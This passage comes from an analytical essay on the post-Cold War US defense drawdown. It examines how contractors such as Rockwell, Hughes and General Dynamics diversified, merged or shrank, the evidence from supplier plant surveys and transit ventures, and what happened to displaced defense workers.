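| TRW | 39% | under 40% |
| Rockwell | 44% | under 40% |
| Hughes | 50% | under 40% |
| Litton | 47% | over 70% |
| McDonnell Douglas | 55% | over 70% |
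| Loral | 75% | over 70% |
| Lockheed and Martin Marietta | 85% and 86% | over 70% (merged) |
| Northrop and Grumman | 90% and 91% | over 70% (merged) |

TRW was already below 40 percent in 1991, so its 1996 figure is not evidence of a change since then. Rockwell's share had to fall only four points to get below that level. The two columns are also not quite comparable, because the first includes space work, some of which may have been civilian. If the later figures exclude space work, part of the apparent fall comes from the difference in definitions.

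The largest changes in defense dependence were increases. Litton went from less than half defense to more than 70 percent because it spun off its civilian oilfield-services and factory-automation businesses as Western Atlas in 1994. McDonnell Douglas had $8.3 billion in nondefense revenue in 1991. If its defense sales had stayed the same, that revenue would have had to fall by nearly half to push its defense dependence above 70 percent. Its airliner business was losing ground in those years, which probably explains most of the increase.

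It would have been hard to predict from the companies' activities in 1993 which of the two groups each would join. *Economic Darwinism in the Defense Industry* (Peck, 1993), a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, reported that eight of the 15 largest contractors were diversifying into commercial markets, including Hughes and Rockwell but also Lockheed, Martin Marietta, Loral and Northrop. Five of the eight were also trying to increase their share of the defense market. Peck concluded that the companies were pursuing diversification, expansion in defense, exports and a retreat to their core businesses to nearly the same degree. A company could announce a commercial venture at little cost, and often did so while making a much larger investment in defense.

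The economic consultants DRI/McGraw-Hill, whose study Platt drew on, predicted the outcome more accurately. They expected contractors to pursue only "modest commercial ventures" in fields close to what they already did well, and most of the highly specialized firms to consolidate.

### Rockwell and Hughes up to 2000

Rockwell became less dependent on defense more through deals and lost orders than through conversion. In 1991 it had $5.2 billion in defense and space revenue and $6.7 billion in other revenue. If it had lost just 14 percent of its defense and space revenue and gained no other revenue, the defense and space share would have fallen from about 44 percent to 40 percent. Oden and Markusen themselves report that the Pentagon's purchases from private firms had shrunk by more than 30 percent since 1989, after inflation.

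Rockwell bought much of its large civilian business. It acquired Allen-Bradley, which made factory controls, in 1985, and Reliance Electric, which made industrial motors, in 1995. In 1996 it sold most of its aerospace and defense operations to Boeing. By 2000 it mainly made industrial automation equipment and avionics (aircraft electronics). It sold the avionics to both airlines and the armed forces.

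Rockwell could reasonably be said to have left the defense industry, but engineers in the division that went to Boeing did much the same work for a new employer. Oden and Markusen had already complained that investment bankers were pushing Rockwell and TRW to get rid of their defense divisions because stock market investors preferred specialized companies. TRW kept its defense business until Northrop Grumman bought the whole company in 2002.

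Hughes is a stronger case. General Motors had bought Hughes Aircraft in 1985 and combined it with Delco, its car electronics maker, so car parts probably accounted for a large part of the $5.9 billion in nondefense revenue that Platt's table shows for 1991. But Hughes also bought General Dynamics's missile business in 1992, which should have raised its defense sales. If those sales had stayed at their 1991 level of $5.8 billion, Hughes would have needed about $2.8 billion in additional civilian sales to cut defense to 40 percent of its total sales.

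At least some of that growth was what conversion advocates had in mind. Hughes had long built satellites for the military, and in 1994 it launched DirecTV, which sold satellite television to households. *Are Defense and Non-Defense Manufacturing Practices All That Different?* (Kelley and Watkins 1998) quotes a former chief executive of Hughes who said that its technical staff were "entirely interchangeable" among satellite projects. The same engineering and manufacturing divisions served military and commercial customers, so the company could move people to commercial work when military orders fell.

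Hughes's defense business then went to Raytheon in 1997, and Boeing bought its satellite factories in 2000. The remaining company mainly provided satellite television and communications and did almost no defense work, but the final drop in its defense dependence came from these sales. DirecTV had shown that a defense contractor could build a large new consumer business, but it employed very different people from a missile plant, and most of the missile and satellite builders ended up at other aerospace companies.

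These two companies were part of a much broader reorganization. Roll Call's *Defense Contracting* (2011) reports that 50 major defense firms consolidated into six over the decade, and that General Motors and General Electric "all but abandoned" defense work. That overstates General Electric's withdrawal. It sold its aerospace division to Martin Marietta in 1993 but kept making military jet engines in the same operation that made airliner engines.

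### Plants that already served both markets

Below the largest companies, the defense industry looked much less isolated from civilian markets. In 1991, Kelley and Watkins surveyed 973 plants in 21 industries that did a lot of precision machining, such as aircraft parts, engines, metalworking machinery and measuring instruments. They asked what share of each plant's 1990 output went to defense agencies or to the prime contractors that supplied them. About 49 percent of plants in these industries did some defense work, which would amount to nearly 40,000 nationwide.

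Of the plants that did defense work, 80.4 percent sold more than half their output to commercial customers. At the median plant, defense made up 15 percent of sales. A typical plant could therefore have lost every military order and kept most of its business, although a loss of that size can still mean layoffs.

Kelley and Watkins also visited plants to see whether military and civilian work were mixed on the shop floor. At Electroid, a New Jersey company with about 100 employees, the same workers and machines made brakes and clutches for industrial machinery, the Apache helicopter and the M1 tank. Military, aerospace and nuclear jobs moved through the plant in blue bins and the rest in tan ones, so that workers would know which pieces came with detailed instructions. Delroyd Worm Gear made replacement gears for Navy ships with no separate equipment, staff or inspections. Tecknit, which made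 shielding against electromagnetic interference, got 50 to 60 percent of its sales from defense and handled military orders like any others, except for extra paperwork at the final inspection.

These results and the picture of large contractors that depended on the Pentagon can both be true, partly because a prime contractor mostly assembles parts that other companies make. Managers at Lockheed Martin's F-16 plant in Fort Worth told Kelley and Watkins that subcontractors accounted for more than 70 percent of the aircraft's cost. The plant's fighters have few possible civilian customers, but a shop that makes gears for them can sell similar gears to a printing-press manufacturer.

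The survey also counted a small machine shop and a large aircraft factory as one plant each, so Kelley and Watkins looked at the value of military goods as well as the number of plants. More than half of that value came from plants that sold mostly to commercial customers, while less than a third came from plants where defense was at least 80 percent of sales. So size alone does not explain the result. But among the plants of large companies that held prime contracts, 22 percent relied on defense for at least half their sales, compared with 12 percent of similar plants that worked only as subcontractors.

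The survey left out some of the most specialized industries, including shipbuilding and tanks, as well as electronics and communications equipment. The 21 industries it covered supplied just over half the durable goods bought for defense, so the 80 percent figure cannot represent the whole defense industry. The survey may also have missed some military work by smaller suppliers, because a shop that sold to another subcontractor rather than a prime contractor could have counted those sales as commercial.

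Company-wide figures can also make contractors look diversified. The 67 publicly traded companies among the 100 largest prime contractors earned an average of only 9 percent of their sales from prime contracts in the five years to 1988, and only nine earned half or more. But the average includes very large companies such as General Motors, for which defense was a sideline. The nine also exclude Lockheed and Northrop, although Platt's table puts them at 85 and 90 percent in 1991. The 9 percent figure covers only prime contracts, so it would miss their subcontract work. In Platt's table, the seven most specialized companies earned 86 percent of their combined revenue from defense and space.

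### Was this conversion?

The integration Kelley and Watkins found already existed in 1990, when the drawdown had barely begun. Their survey data cannot distinguish plants that had recently moved into commercial work from those that had done it for decades. Delroyd and Electroid did not need converting because they already served both markets. Delroyd had supplied the military since the Second World War while serving commercial customers, and Electroid was an industrial supplier that began taking defense orders in 1981, during the Reagan buildup.

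Measuring conversion would require going back to the same plants several years later to find out what replaced the lost military orders. Kelley and Watkins did compare their results with a 1988 Census Bureau survey and found no evidence that the share of plants doing defense work had fallen by 1991, but that comparison ends too early to cover most of the cuts.

Kelley and Watkins argued that defense suppliers were in a good position to find more civilian business and faced few technical or organizational barriers to doing so. Sixty-six percent of them had programmable machine tools, which a worker can switch from one product to another by changing the software, compared with 50 percent of plants with no defense work. Defense plants also tended to cooperate more closely with their suppliers, customers or competitors.

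This is encouraging, but a flexible plant still needs orders. The Pentagon may also have chosen suppliers that were already well equipped, in which case defense work did not give them their better machines. According to MIT News, Kelley and Watkins wrote in an earlier version of the research that plants might have mixed military and commercial work partly because manufacturers were weak in commercial markets during the 1980s. Some plants may have taken defense orders because they were struggling to sell anything else.

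These results undermine the common assumption that defense firms could not succeed commercially without a partner to teach them. Officials who ran TRP shared that doubt. It was reasonable for a missile division, but thousands of the division's suppliers had already been selling to commercial customers.

### How smaller suppliers fared

There is less evidence on what happened to small suppliers after 1991. GAO surveyed a random sample of small California aerospace businesses that had supplied large military aircraft programs. Kelley and Watkins report that 94 percent of them stayed in business from 1992 to 1995, and another 3 percent merged or were bought. That survival rate is surprisingly high for a region that lost so many aerospace jobs. But a machine shop can stay open with half its former workforce, and the survival rate does not show whether the owners found new customers.

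Business owners in Los Angeles were much gloomier. For *Technology and Jobs*, Flaming and Drayse (1994) asked companies there about their progress two years after an earlier survey of the region's aerospace firms. The Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that 88 percent of the executives who responded thought local and federal governments had dealt ineffectively with the aerospace slump. Flaming told the newspaper that conversion had been a failure "by any definition".

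His verdict concerned efforts to help defense companies find commercial markets and is less convincing as a judgment on the economy's wider adjustment. By the time of the survey, high-technology firms in the region that did no defense work had shrunk by 20 percent over five years, so a defense supplier looking for new customers was entering a market where established commercial firms were also struggling. The executives' dissatisfaction with government programs also does not measure their civilian sales.

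The Economic Roundtable, the Los Angeles research group that ran the survey, pointed out that companies took part in conversion programs voluntarily. A program could offer a supplier help with a new product, but the owner might prefer to wait for military orders or run a smaller business.

Oden and Markusen were more optimistic. They wrote that hundreds of smaller contractors had followed Rockwell, Hughes and TRW in reducing their defense dependence, but a small shop, like a large company, can become less dependent just by losing its military orders. More usefully, they found that firms of all sizes took two to seven years to change direction, and that those with committed managers and enough money to cover the transition often succeeded. A supplier that began in 1992 might therefore have had little to report in a 1994 survey.

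The studies measured such different things that their results are easiest to compare side by side:

| Study | Unit measured | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | Six defense business units of large contractors | 1980s peaks to 1993 | Sales down 21–54%, jobs down 30–76%, research and bidding costs down 31–71% |
| Platt | Ten aerospace and defense companies | 1987–91 | Nondefense sales up almost 12% a year, defense sales flat, before inflation |
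| Peck | 15 largest contractors | Up to 1993 | Eight diversifying, five of them also expanding in defense |
| Oden and Markusen | Eight large contractors | About 1996 | Three under 40% defense-dependent, five over 70% |
| Powers and Markusen | Nine major contractors | 1989–97 | Sales down 5.7%, jobs down more than 11% |
| Gribbin and colleagues | 56 large contractors, falling to 42 | 1984–89 and 1993–98 | Defense sales and research intensity down, no significant fall in median total sales |
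| Kelley and Watkins | 973 machining plants, about half doing defense work | Sales in 1990 | 80.4% of defense plants sold more than half their output commercially |
| Flaming and Drayse | Companies in the Los Angeles region | Published 1994 | 88% of executives called the government response ineffective |

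## Why did some contractors convert and others not?

Skeptics of conversion said defense firms did not know how to run a commercial business. Many advocates replied that firms could learn, but that investors and the government had made it more profitable to stay in defense. The disagreement matters for policy because a commercial partner can help a company that lacks skills, but will do little for one that has no reason to leave defense.

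### A business built around one customer

Under a cost-plus contract, the Pentagon reimburses a contractor's costs and adds a fee, so finding a cheaper way to build a radar may earn the company very little. OTA's *Defense Companies* (1992), a chapter of *After the Cold War*, says most large contractors were geared to making small numbers of specialized, expensive products. In 1990, Boeing built about twelve 737 airliners a month and planned to finish its work on one B-2 bomber a month.

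Government oversight raised contractors' overheads. The Pentagon had more than 25,000 auditors, investigators and inspectors, and contractors employed tens of thousands of their own auditors to respond to them. A commercial product made in the same division would bear part of that cost. Rockwell's Collins business, a leader in both military and commercial avionics, kept the two sides separate except in research and development.

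Contractors also sold to few buyers and had no need for dealers or shops. Raytheon had developed a commercial microwave oven from its radar work by the late 1950s, but sold it mostly to hospitals and restaurants. "We knew almost nothing about commercial marketing," an executive later said. The company made a serious effort to reach households only after it bought Amana Refrigeration, a consumer appliance company, in 1965.

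Some barriers came more from government rules than from a lack of skills. If a company used technology developed at the Pentagon's expense in a product for other customers, it usually had to repay part of the development cost. The Pentagon could also pass a contractor's technical data to competing firms. Both rules made a civilian product less attractive even to a company that knew how to make and sell it.

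Contractors were also short of money. OTA cites an estimate that debt in the defense aerospace industry rose from 28 percent of capitalization in 1981 to 34 percent in 1989. Northrop and McDonnell Douglas had reportedly spent $750 million of their own money on a fighter competition they lost. In late 1990, aerospace stocks sold for 5 to 8 times earnings, compared with 13 to 14 for the Dow Jones index, so selling shares was an expensive way to pay for a new venture.

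Advocates of conversion accepted much of this. Markusen and Hill wrote that a "wall of separation" had grown between weapons makers and competitive commerce, and that the corporate culture behind it would be very hard to change. They concluded that the government should help these companies enter commercial markets, whereas skeptics thought the companies should stay in defense.

### Augustine's case against conversion

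Advocates of conversion often pointed to the rapid return to civilian production after the Second World War. Norman Augustine, the chief executive of Martin Marietta and one of the best-known skeptics, responded with Kenneth Adelman in Foreign Affairs in 1992. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Call to Conversion* reports that they called the postwar change "reconversion", because companies that had made weapons temporarily were going back to their regular products. Automakers had stored their tooling after Pearl Harbor and were building 1942 models again within weeks of the war's end, but a company that had always made missiles had no earlier product to return to.

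Augustine was right that 1945 is a poor model for the 1990s. His argument removes the best example of successful conversion, but it does not show that a company without a prewar product line must fail to convert.

Martin Marietta was finding civilian work. Its information systems group aimed for 15 percent annual growth in sales to civilian agencies. It coordinated the Federal Aviation Administration's $16 billion upgrade of weather and air traffic systems, and it sold mail-sorting machines to the Postal Service. These customers bought through government contracts, which Martin Marietta understood. This suggests a narrower version of the capability argument, that contractors could often handle civilian technology but not commercial selling.

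### Buses and rail cars

Skeptics relied heavily on three ventures into mass transit in the 1970s. All three went badly, but for different reasons.

Rohr Industries, which made housings for aircraft engines, entered the rail car business in the mid-1960s because its new president wanted the company to meet human needs, not because defense orders were falling. It bid below its expected costs to win a contract for 450 cars for the San Francisco Bay Area's new rail system, and later took an order for 300 from Washington, D.C. It also promised cars far more advanced than existing ones. The cars for both systems arrived late and had persistent trouble with brakes, doors and seals. Rohr left the business in 1976 after continuing losses.

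In 1978, fearing fewer orders for its F-14 fighter, Grumman bought the bus maker Flxible from Rohr. This was not really an attempt at conversion, because Grumman did not use its own technology, equipment or workforce, and the new bus was a Rohr design. After part of the frame snapped on a bus in New York, inspections found that four major components of the chassis were likely to crack. Grumman had to retrofit about 2,900 buses and sold Flxible in 1983.

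The defense industry's habits still contributed to the failure. Flxible had tested the bus the way aerospace companies test their products, with computer analysis, a test to destruction and a drive on a "torture track", but had not run it for long on ordinary, potholed city streets.

Boeing Vertol's rail car project came closest to conversion. Between 75 and 85 percent of its engineers, and nearly all its production workers, had worked on helicopters. The company was counting on a national market. The federal agency that paid 80 percent of cities' capital costs for transit wanted cities to buy a standard car, and forecasts put demand at about 2,000 cars in the 1970s. In 1973, Boeing won its first order, from Boston and San Francisco.

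Boeing agreed to a schedule for Boston that left no time for thorough testing. The first cars began service in January 1977, and within weeks their brakes and other major parts had problems. Boeing made more than 65 design changes in a year, settled without delivering the last 40 cars and lost tens of millions of dollars. But Boeing then fixed the design, according to OTA. The modified cars in San Francisco proved reliable, and 200 cars for Chicago, under a contract that allowed time for testing, also performed well. Some of OTA's information came from an official at Allied Signal Aerospace, a partner in the Boston and San Francisco order, so its assessment of those cars may be generous.

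Boeing left the market anyway at the end of the decade. Demand had been weaker than forecast, and the transit agency was withdrawing its support for the standard car, so each city could ask for its own design. Defense orders were also rising again. Boeing had learned to make the cars by then, so the lack of skill that caused its trouble in Boston does not explain its exit.

Experienced commercial companies also found the transit business difficult. Federal transit subsidies, adjusted for inflation, fell from $5.6 billion in 1981 to $2.9 billion in 1988, and Pullman, Budd and General Motors all left the industry. So the transit ventures are weaker evidence about defense firms than skeptics assumed.

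Allied Signal's experience supports the capability explanation better, even though its products worked. The company was the dominant supplier of electronic controls for North American transit systems for 15 years, but it did little better than break even. It never had enough orders to justify a separate division, so it made the controls alongside its aerospace products, at costs that reflected military requirements. It sold the business in 1988.

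A 1991 survey of executives at 125 defense companies, which OTA cites, had more favorable results. Half had tried a commercial venture in the previous five years, and half of those reported success. But the executives were judging their own ventures, some of which were purchases of existing commercial companies.

### Mergers, investors and exports

According to the incentive explanation, a contractor with good engineers and a promising civilian product could still earn more by buying a competitor. Oden and Markusen reported in 1996 that contractors' profits and price-to-earnings ratios had risen, which they called unprecedented while defense was shrinking. Investment bankers favored "pure play" firms, which have a single line of business. The usual argument is that such firms are easier to value, and that investors who want some civilian business can buy shares in another firm.

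The Pentagon was also encouraging consolidation. Defense News (2016) repeats a well-known industry story in which Defense Secretary Les Aspin called in the heads of the 15 largest contractors in 1993 and told them to start combining. Augustine then bid for Grumman but could not agree on a price. The following year, his company and Lockheed agreed to merge, which he later described as partly necessary.

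In July 1993, the Pentagon announced that it would help pay for the reorganization that followed such mergers. GAO's *Defense Contractor Restructuring* (1998) explains how this worked. A contractor that bought a rival took over the rival's contracts. On many of these, the Pentagon's payment depended on the contractor's allowable costs, which could now include the cost of closing plants, moving equipment and laying off workers. A contracting officer first had to determine that the merger would probably lower the Pentagon's overall costs or preserve a critical defense capability.

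Suppose a merged company spends $100 million closing a factory, and 60 percent of its business is qualifying Pentagon work. It can recover up to $60 million from the Pentagon. If the closure saves $300 million over the next five years, the Pentagon should get $180 million of that through lower overhead charges, leaving it $120 million ahead.

Congress became concerned about the payments and tightened the rules. From 1994, a senior official had to certify that the savings estimates used audited cost data and that the Pentagon should save money overall. For mergers after September 1996, the expected savings generally had to be at least twice the cost.

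GAO examined seven combinations that came before the two-to-one rule. The Pentagon expected to pay about $0.9 billion of the costs, nearly half of it for the merger of Lockheed and Martin Marietta. It expected its share of the savings to be $4.1 billion, or $3.3 billion after subtracting those costs.

The mergers reduced contractors' costs by hundreds of millions of dollars, but GAO could seldom link those savings to a lower price for a weapon. In the clearest case, it found that the price of a howitzer contract fell by $1.8 million, or about 4 percent. Some of the savings would probably have happened without a merger. Lockheed Martin credited restructuring with eliminating 1,153 support jobs in one business segment in 1995, but Lockheed had planned before the merger to cut 849 jobs of all kinds there. GAO thought Lockheed Martin might have overstated the savings by $170 million as a result.

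The payments could discourage conversion whether or not they saved taxpayers money. Oden and Markusen complained that a contractor buying a commercial company to learn its market received no such help. A company could also recover part of the cost of closing a plant, but the overhead rules that the Defense Conversion Commission had wanted to relax might penalize it for trying to put the plant to civilian use.

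However, reimbursement cannot explain why consolidation began, since General Dynamics had already sold its missile business to Hughes in 1992. The payments were also small relative to the companies. The Pentagon's share of the Lockheed–Martin Marietta merger costs was about $0.4 billion, while the two companies had combined sales of $16 billion in 1990. The payments probably made mergers more attractive, but many would have happened without them.

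The American Prospect describes merger and export subsidies as worth billions of dollars more than conversion spending. The seven combinations account for less than $1 billion of that total, so the claim depends on the value of the export subsidies.

Support for arms exports had begun under President Bush. When OTA asked company officials how the government could ease the drawdown, most ranked looser export controls first. The State Department told embassies to help arms exporters, and the administration proposed up to $1 billion in loan guarantees for buyers in NATO countries, Australia, Japan and Israel. Powers and Markusen criticized the Clinton administration for continuing to encourage foreign sales over civilian diversification.

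Exports gave companies a reason to keep a weapons line open when the Pentagon was buying less. The Pentagon planned to cut its purchases of General Dynamics' F-16 from 150 to 48 and place its last order in 1993. The company then won a fighter sale to South Korea by offering a lower price and more technology than McDonnell Douglas. But there were too few such sales for every contractor, because world military spending was falling. The Korean deal was also expected to let Korea build some of the aircraft itself, which would leave less work for American plants.

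### The projects at Grumman and Librascope

The most direct evidence for the incentive explanation would be a promising civilian project that a merger stopped. Oden and Markusen give two examples, saying that Northrop's takeover of Grumman ended conversion efforts on Long Island and that Loral's purchase of Librascope, a Los Angeles defense firm, sidelined efforts there. In their view, managers at merged companies were too busy combining operations and paying off debt to develop new products.

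*The Lockheed-Martin Merger* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) included a comment that the merger could not bring in more revenue and would have to pay off through lower costs. Northrop Grumman had similar priorities. It closed Grumman's headquarters in Bethpage, New York, and expected to save about $215 million over five years, according to GAO.

But the two examples are weak evidence, because Oden and Markusen's article does not describe the projects or report how much the companies had spent on them or whether they had customers. Northrop and Loral might have stopped ventures that were already failing. In Peck's 1993 classification of contractors' strategies, Grumman was concentrating on its core business, while Northrop and Loral were both diversifying. Grumman may still have had smaller civilian projects, but the classification makes it harder to argue that a company committed to conversion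 was taken over by one that opposed it.

### General Dynamics and the case for shrinking

Murray Weidenbaum, who had chaired President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, argued that contractors were best at making weapons and should shrink if they could not sell enough of them. The American Prospect reports that he thought the market would redistribute the workers and technology better than the government would. If a weapons company gives its spare cash to shareholders, they can invest it in businesses that already know their customers, whereas its managers might spend it on another unfamiliar product that proves faulty, as happened with buses.

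General Dynamics followed this approach more openly than any other large contractor. Its employment fell from 105,400 in 1987 to 85,000 in the fall of 1991, and it planned to reach 63,000 by the end of 1994. It cut its planned capital spending for 1990 to 1993 by $1 billion, to $575 million, and halved research and development spending from the level of the previous four years, while planning to raise dividends. It also put Cessna, a maker of small aircraft, up for sale five years after buying it.

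General Dynamics had good reasons for caution. Its long-term debt had grown from $18 million in 1984 to $636 million in 1990, and the Pentagon had just canceled the A-12 attack plane it was developing with McDonnell Douglas. Selling divisions to companies that could combine them with similar work also saved some money. After Martin Marietta bought General Dynamics' space launch business, it closed factories around San Diego and moved production to Denver. Company officials told GAO that this cut the expected cost of completing three Air Force rocket contracts by $223 million. Air Force officials agreed that costs had fallen but could not say how much was due to the move.

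Managers also had a personal stake in the strategy. A bonus plan tied the pay of the chief executive, William Anders, and about 25 other executives to the company's stock price. In 1991, these executives received bonuses worth about three times their annual base pay. In November, the board replaced the plan with more conventional stock options. The bonuses gave managers little reason to risk money on a civilian product that might take years to earn anything. They do not show that the strategy was wrong, since shareholders might have benefited just as much without such large bonuses.

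The company used political pressure as well as the market, threatening to close its submarine yard in Groton unless it received every contract for the new Seawolf submarine. The American Prospect argued that Weidenbaum had ignored this kind of pressure, and that companies, unions and towns would join forces to defend local contracts. In 1996, Congress added $11 billion to the military budget, mainly for older systems such as the Seawolf and the B-2.

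Both the argument for shrinking and the incentive explanation imply that General Dynamics stayed in defense because it expected to earn more there. They differ on whether the government should have tried to change that calculation. The answer depends partly on what happened to workers and towns after the company left, which its payments to shareholders do not measure.

### What successful firms had in common

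Oden and Markusen emphasized that conversion took committed managers and the money for a two-to-seven-year transition. Cases in OTA's chapter suggest that it also depended on the choice of new product, which was usually close to something the company already made.

| Company or division | Military work | Civilian work | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frisby | Aircraft hydraulics | Commercial aircraft parts, oil-drilling valves | Defense fell from 90% to 25% of business, starting in 1987 |
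| Rolm | Rugged computers | Business telephone exchanges | Exchanges made up half of business by 1982, eight years after planning began |
| Sundstrand | Aircraft components | Commercial aircraft components | Defense fell from as much as 60% to 25% in 1985–90 |
| General Electric's Re-Entry Division | Missile heat shields | Housing and other projects | Pentagon share fell from 100% to 50% in 1967–80 |

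Rolm's managers estimated that they already had 80 percent of the technology they needed to make telephone exchanges. The company hired new people for sales and marketing, and sold its first exchange two years after it began exploring the idea. Its military sales were holding up, so it did not have to finance the change while its main business was collapsing.

Frisby, with about 100 employees, had a harder start. It had spent $300,000 on a hydraulic system for an Air Force trainer that the Pentagon canceled in 1987, and it received $40,000 in compensation. Frisby hired salespeople on commission, removed a layer of management and trained every worker in a second skill. Boeing, already a customer, demanded that suppliers cut prices by 25 percent and hold them there for five years, and Frisby agreed. Boeing came to account for 40 percent of Frisby's sales. Frisby reported growing sales and no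 layoffs.

The General Electric division shows how much depended on the people in charge. As missile work ran down, its director started several civilian projects to keep his engineers together. The most successful was manufactured housing, which lost its federal subsidies in 1973 but survived abroad for a few years and earned $6 million from a sale of 450 houses to Saudi Arabia. The division's interest in civilian projects faded after the Reagan buildup brought new military orders and a new chairman, Jack Welch, wanted General Electric only in businesses where it could be first or second.

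Some of the ideas General Electric abandoned did better at other companies. It had developed a remote-controlled arm that was too sophisticated for undersea maintenance, and it sold the technology to a small submarine company, which made a simpler and cheaper version. The original design put performance ahead of cost, as was typical in defense work. A smaller company could also accept a profit that General Electric would have considered too low.

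Some contractors had the skills, equipment and motivation to convert but struggled to find commercial customers. In 1991, OTA visited several machine shops in Massachusetts that preferred commercial work and could do it on the machines they already had. One had 17 well-trained employees and an excellent reputation, but the region was in a deep recession, and its owners were spending most of their time looking for new commercial customers without much success. Many TRP projects also lacked customers.

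These success stories share a weakness as evidence, because researchers looked for firms that had converted and then asked what had helped. Firms that failed may also have had committed managers, and it is easy to call managers committed after they succeed. A better study would measure commitment in advance, for example by how much of its own money a company set aside for a civilian product.

### What would separate the explanations?

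Comparing contractors that converted with those that did not is a poor way to tell whether ability or expected profit made the difference, because a company with better commercial skills also expects to earn more from civilian work. Peck found that the fit between a company's existing skills and the available markets influenced its choice of strategy the most. This could be because companies avoided work they could not do, or because they chose the work that would pay best.

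A better test would look at companies whose incentives changed while their skills stayed the same. The military buildup that began around 1980 comes close. Boeing Vertol and General Electric's Re-Entry Division had both gained civilian experience by then, and both went back to defense. So did Ingalls, a Mississippi shipyard that had won 10 percent of the market for a type of offshore drilling rig between 1979 and 1982. These returns to defense are the best evidence that incentives mattered, but transit subsidies fell in the same years, so Boeing might have left the rail car business even without new military orders.

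Researchers could have compared civilian projects from the 1990s at companies that were taken over with similar projects at companies that stayed independent. They would have needed to know what each project cost, what sales its managers expected and why it stopped. If promising projects ended soon after takeovers but similar ones continued at independent companies, the incentive explanation would be much stronger. If both groups failed at about the same rate, a lack of skill or customers would be more likely. Researchers could also have used the Pentagon's 1993 decision to reimburse merger costs, and the stricter rules that followed, to make further comparisons.

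None of the main studies of the drawdown collected such records. Even GAO's figures on research spending at six defense units did not separate civilian projects from military ones. The available evidence suggests that inexperience explains the early failures of the transit ventures fairly well, while incentives better explain why companies gave up civilian work they had learned to do.

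## What happened to the workers who lost defense jobs?

Many people who lost defense jobs moved into civilian work, including people whose employers never tried to enter civilian markets. But the move was often slow and usually meant lower pay. No study followed a national sample of these workers, so the evidence comes from particular states, companies and assistance programs.

### Getting help after a layoff

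The main federal program was the Economic Dislocation and Worker Adjustment Assistance Act (EDWAA), which Congress passed in 1988 for people who had lost jobs in any industry. Workers generally qualified if their plant had closed for good or if they had little chance of returning to the same industry or occupation. The Labor Department divided most of the money among the states by formula, and the states passed it to local agencies.

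Help was supposed to begin before the last day of work. Another 1988 law generally required companies with at least 100 employees to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. In New England, however, some assistance centers opened only after the layoffs, because they had too little notice or their funding came late. Officials there said that fewer workers registered when services were delayed, according to *The Costs of Defense-Related Layoffs in New England* (1995) by Kodrzycki, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Her later study of Massachusetts, *Laid-Off Workers in a Time of Structural Change* (1996), found that people who signed up early tended to be jobless for less time, although they may also have been the most eager to find work.

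A typical training course lasted 9 to 12 weeks. Most trainees lived on state unemployment insurance, which normally ran out after 26 weeks. A machinist who spent 10 weeks looking for work before enrolling would have 16 weeks of benefits left, enough for a short course in computer repair but not for a nursing qualification. Congress temporarily extended benefits in the early 1990s, but a worker choosing a long course could not be sure of another extension.

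Many workers also got poor advice. According to Powers and Markusen, funding rules limited individual counseling, so local agencies often gave workers a standard list of growing occupations. The projections for Los Angeles ranked retail salesperson, office clerk and security guard highest. The agencies also usually didn't work closely with the officials who were trying to attract employers. A state economic development official in New Jersey told researchers, "Anything to do with laid off workers we don't get involved with."

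The Labor Department reported that 72 percent of people who completed the EDWAA program in fiscal 1995 found jobs, but this rate left out everyone who was still enrolled. Among the New England defense workers who lost their jobs in 1991 or earlier, 48 percent had found work after two years, 28 percent had stopped using the centers, and the rest were still looking or in training. Kodrzycki calculates that the federal method would have given this group a placement rate of 63 percent.

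Powers and Markusen conclude that defense workers did neither better nor worse than other people in EDWAA. But they compare the official placement rates with surveys that counted people who were still looking for work, so the comparison could make defense workers' results look worse than they were.

### Jobs and pay in the regional surveys

The most detailed evidence comes from Kodrzycki's study of about 5,000 civilians in Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont who had lost jobs at defense contractors or military bases and registered at an assistance center. After 18 months, 49 percent had found work, 30 percent were unemployed or in training, and 21 percent had stopped using the centers. Some of that last group may have found jobs on their own, while others had retired or given up.

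Powers and Markusen collected results from several other groups:

| Workers | Re-employed | Pay loss among those re-employed |
|---|---|---|
| 132 former Unisys workers, Flemington, New Jersey | 27% after one year | 46% on average |
| Former McDonnell Douglas workers, St. Louis | 45% after one year | 44% on average |
| About 5,000 center clients, Maine, Massachusetts and Vermont | 49% after 18 months | 18% at the median |
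| 715 union aerospace workers, Seattle and Marietta, Georgia | 65% | 20% on average |

The union members' results look best partly because their old employers had recalled 23 percent of them and some members had worked mainly on commercial aircraft. In New Jersey, half of the Unisys group was in retraining after a year, so its employment rate was low partly because some people had put off looking for a job.

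From this evidence, Powers and Markusen estimate that most of the workers displaced between 1987 and 1997 were working for less than their old wages, and that a "sizable minority" had lost half their earnings or more. The estimate that most earned less is well supported for people who found new jobs, since 64 percent of those in New England took a noticeable pay cut. It is less certain for displaced workers as a whole, because many had retired or could no longer be tracked. The estimate of how many lost at least half their earnings is harder to check. Only 23 percent of the re-employed New Englanders had lost more than 40 percent of their hourly pay, so the share who had lost half was smaller still. That share was probably higher in New Jersey and St. Louis, where the average loss was over 40 percent.

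Oden and Markusen cite surveys from defense-dependent regions in which only about a third of laid-off workers found jobs that matched their old pay, benefits and security. They do not say whether that means a third of everyone laid off or a third of those who found work. The New England figures fit the second reading better, since 36 percent of re-employed workers there earned at least 95 percent of their former hourly wage. Only about half of the laid-off workers had found work after 18 months, so fewer than a fifth of them all were known to earn that much by then, even without considering benefits or security.

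The pay figures also give some idea of how well defense skills carried over. Suppose two similar defense workers had earned $12 and $13 an hour. If the first took a new job at $9.60, Kodrzycki's model predicts that the second would earn just under $10, keeping only about 40 cents of the extra dollar. The other 60 cents might have been pay for a specialized welding skill that other employers didn't need. But it might also have come from seniority or a union contract, in which case the worker could have lost it even if their skills transferred fully.

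Most people in Massachusetts who found work stayed in broadly similar occupations. Professional, technical and managerial jobs accounted for 37 percent of their old jobs and 36 percent of their new ones. Production work fell from 48 to 43 percent, while the share of clerical, sales and service jobs rose. The shift between industries was much larger. In Massachusetts and Vermont, 93 percent had worked in manufacturing before, but only 41 percent were known to work in it afterward. Some of that 41 percent may have gone to another defense plant, so the figures do not show exactly how many people left military work.

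### The 39 percent who disappeared from California's records

According to Oden and Markusen, a study by the research organization RAND found that 39 percent of the people who left California's aerospace industry between 1989 and 1994 did not reappear on the state's employment rolls.

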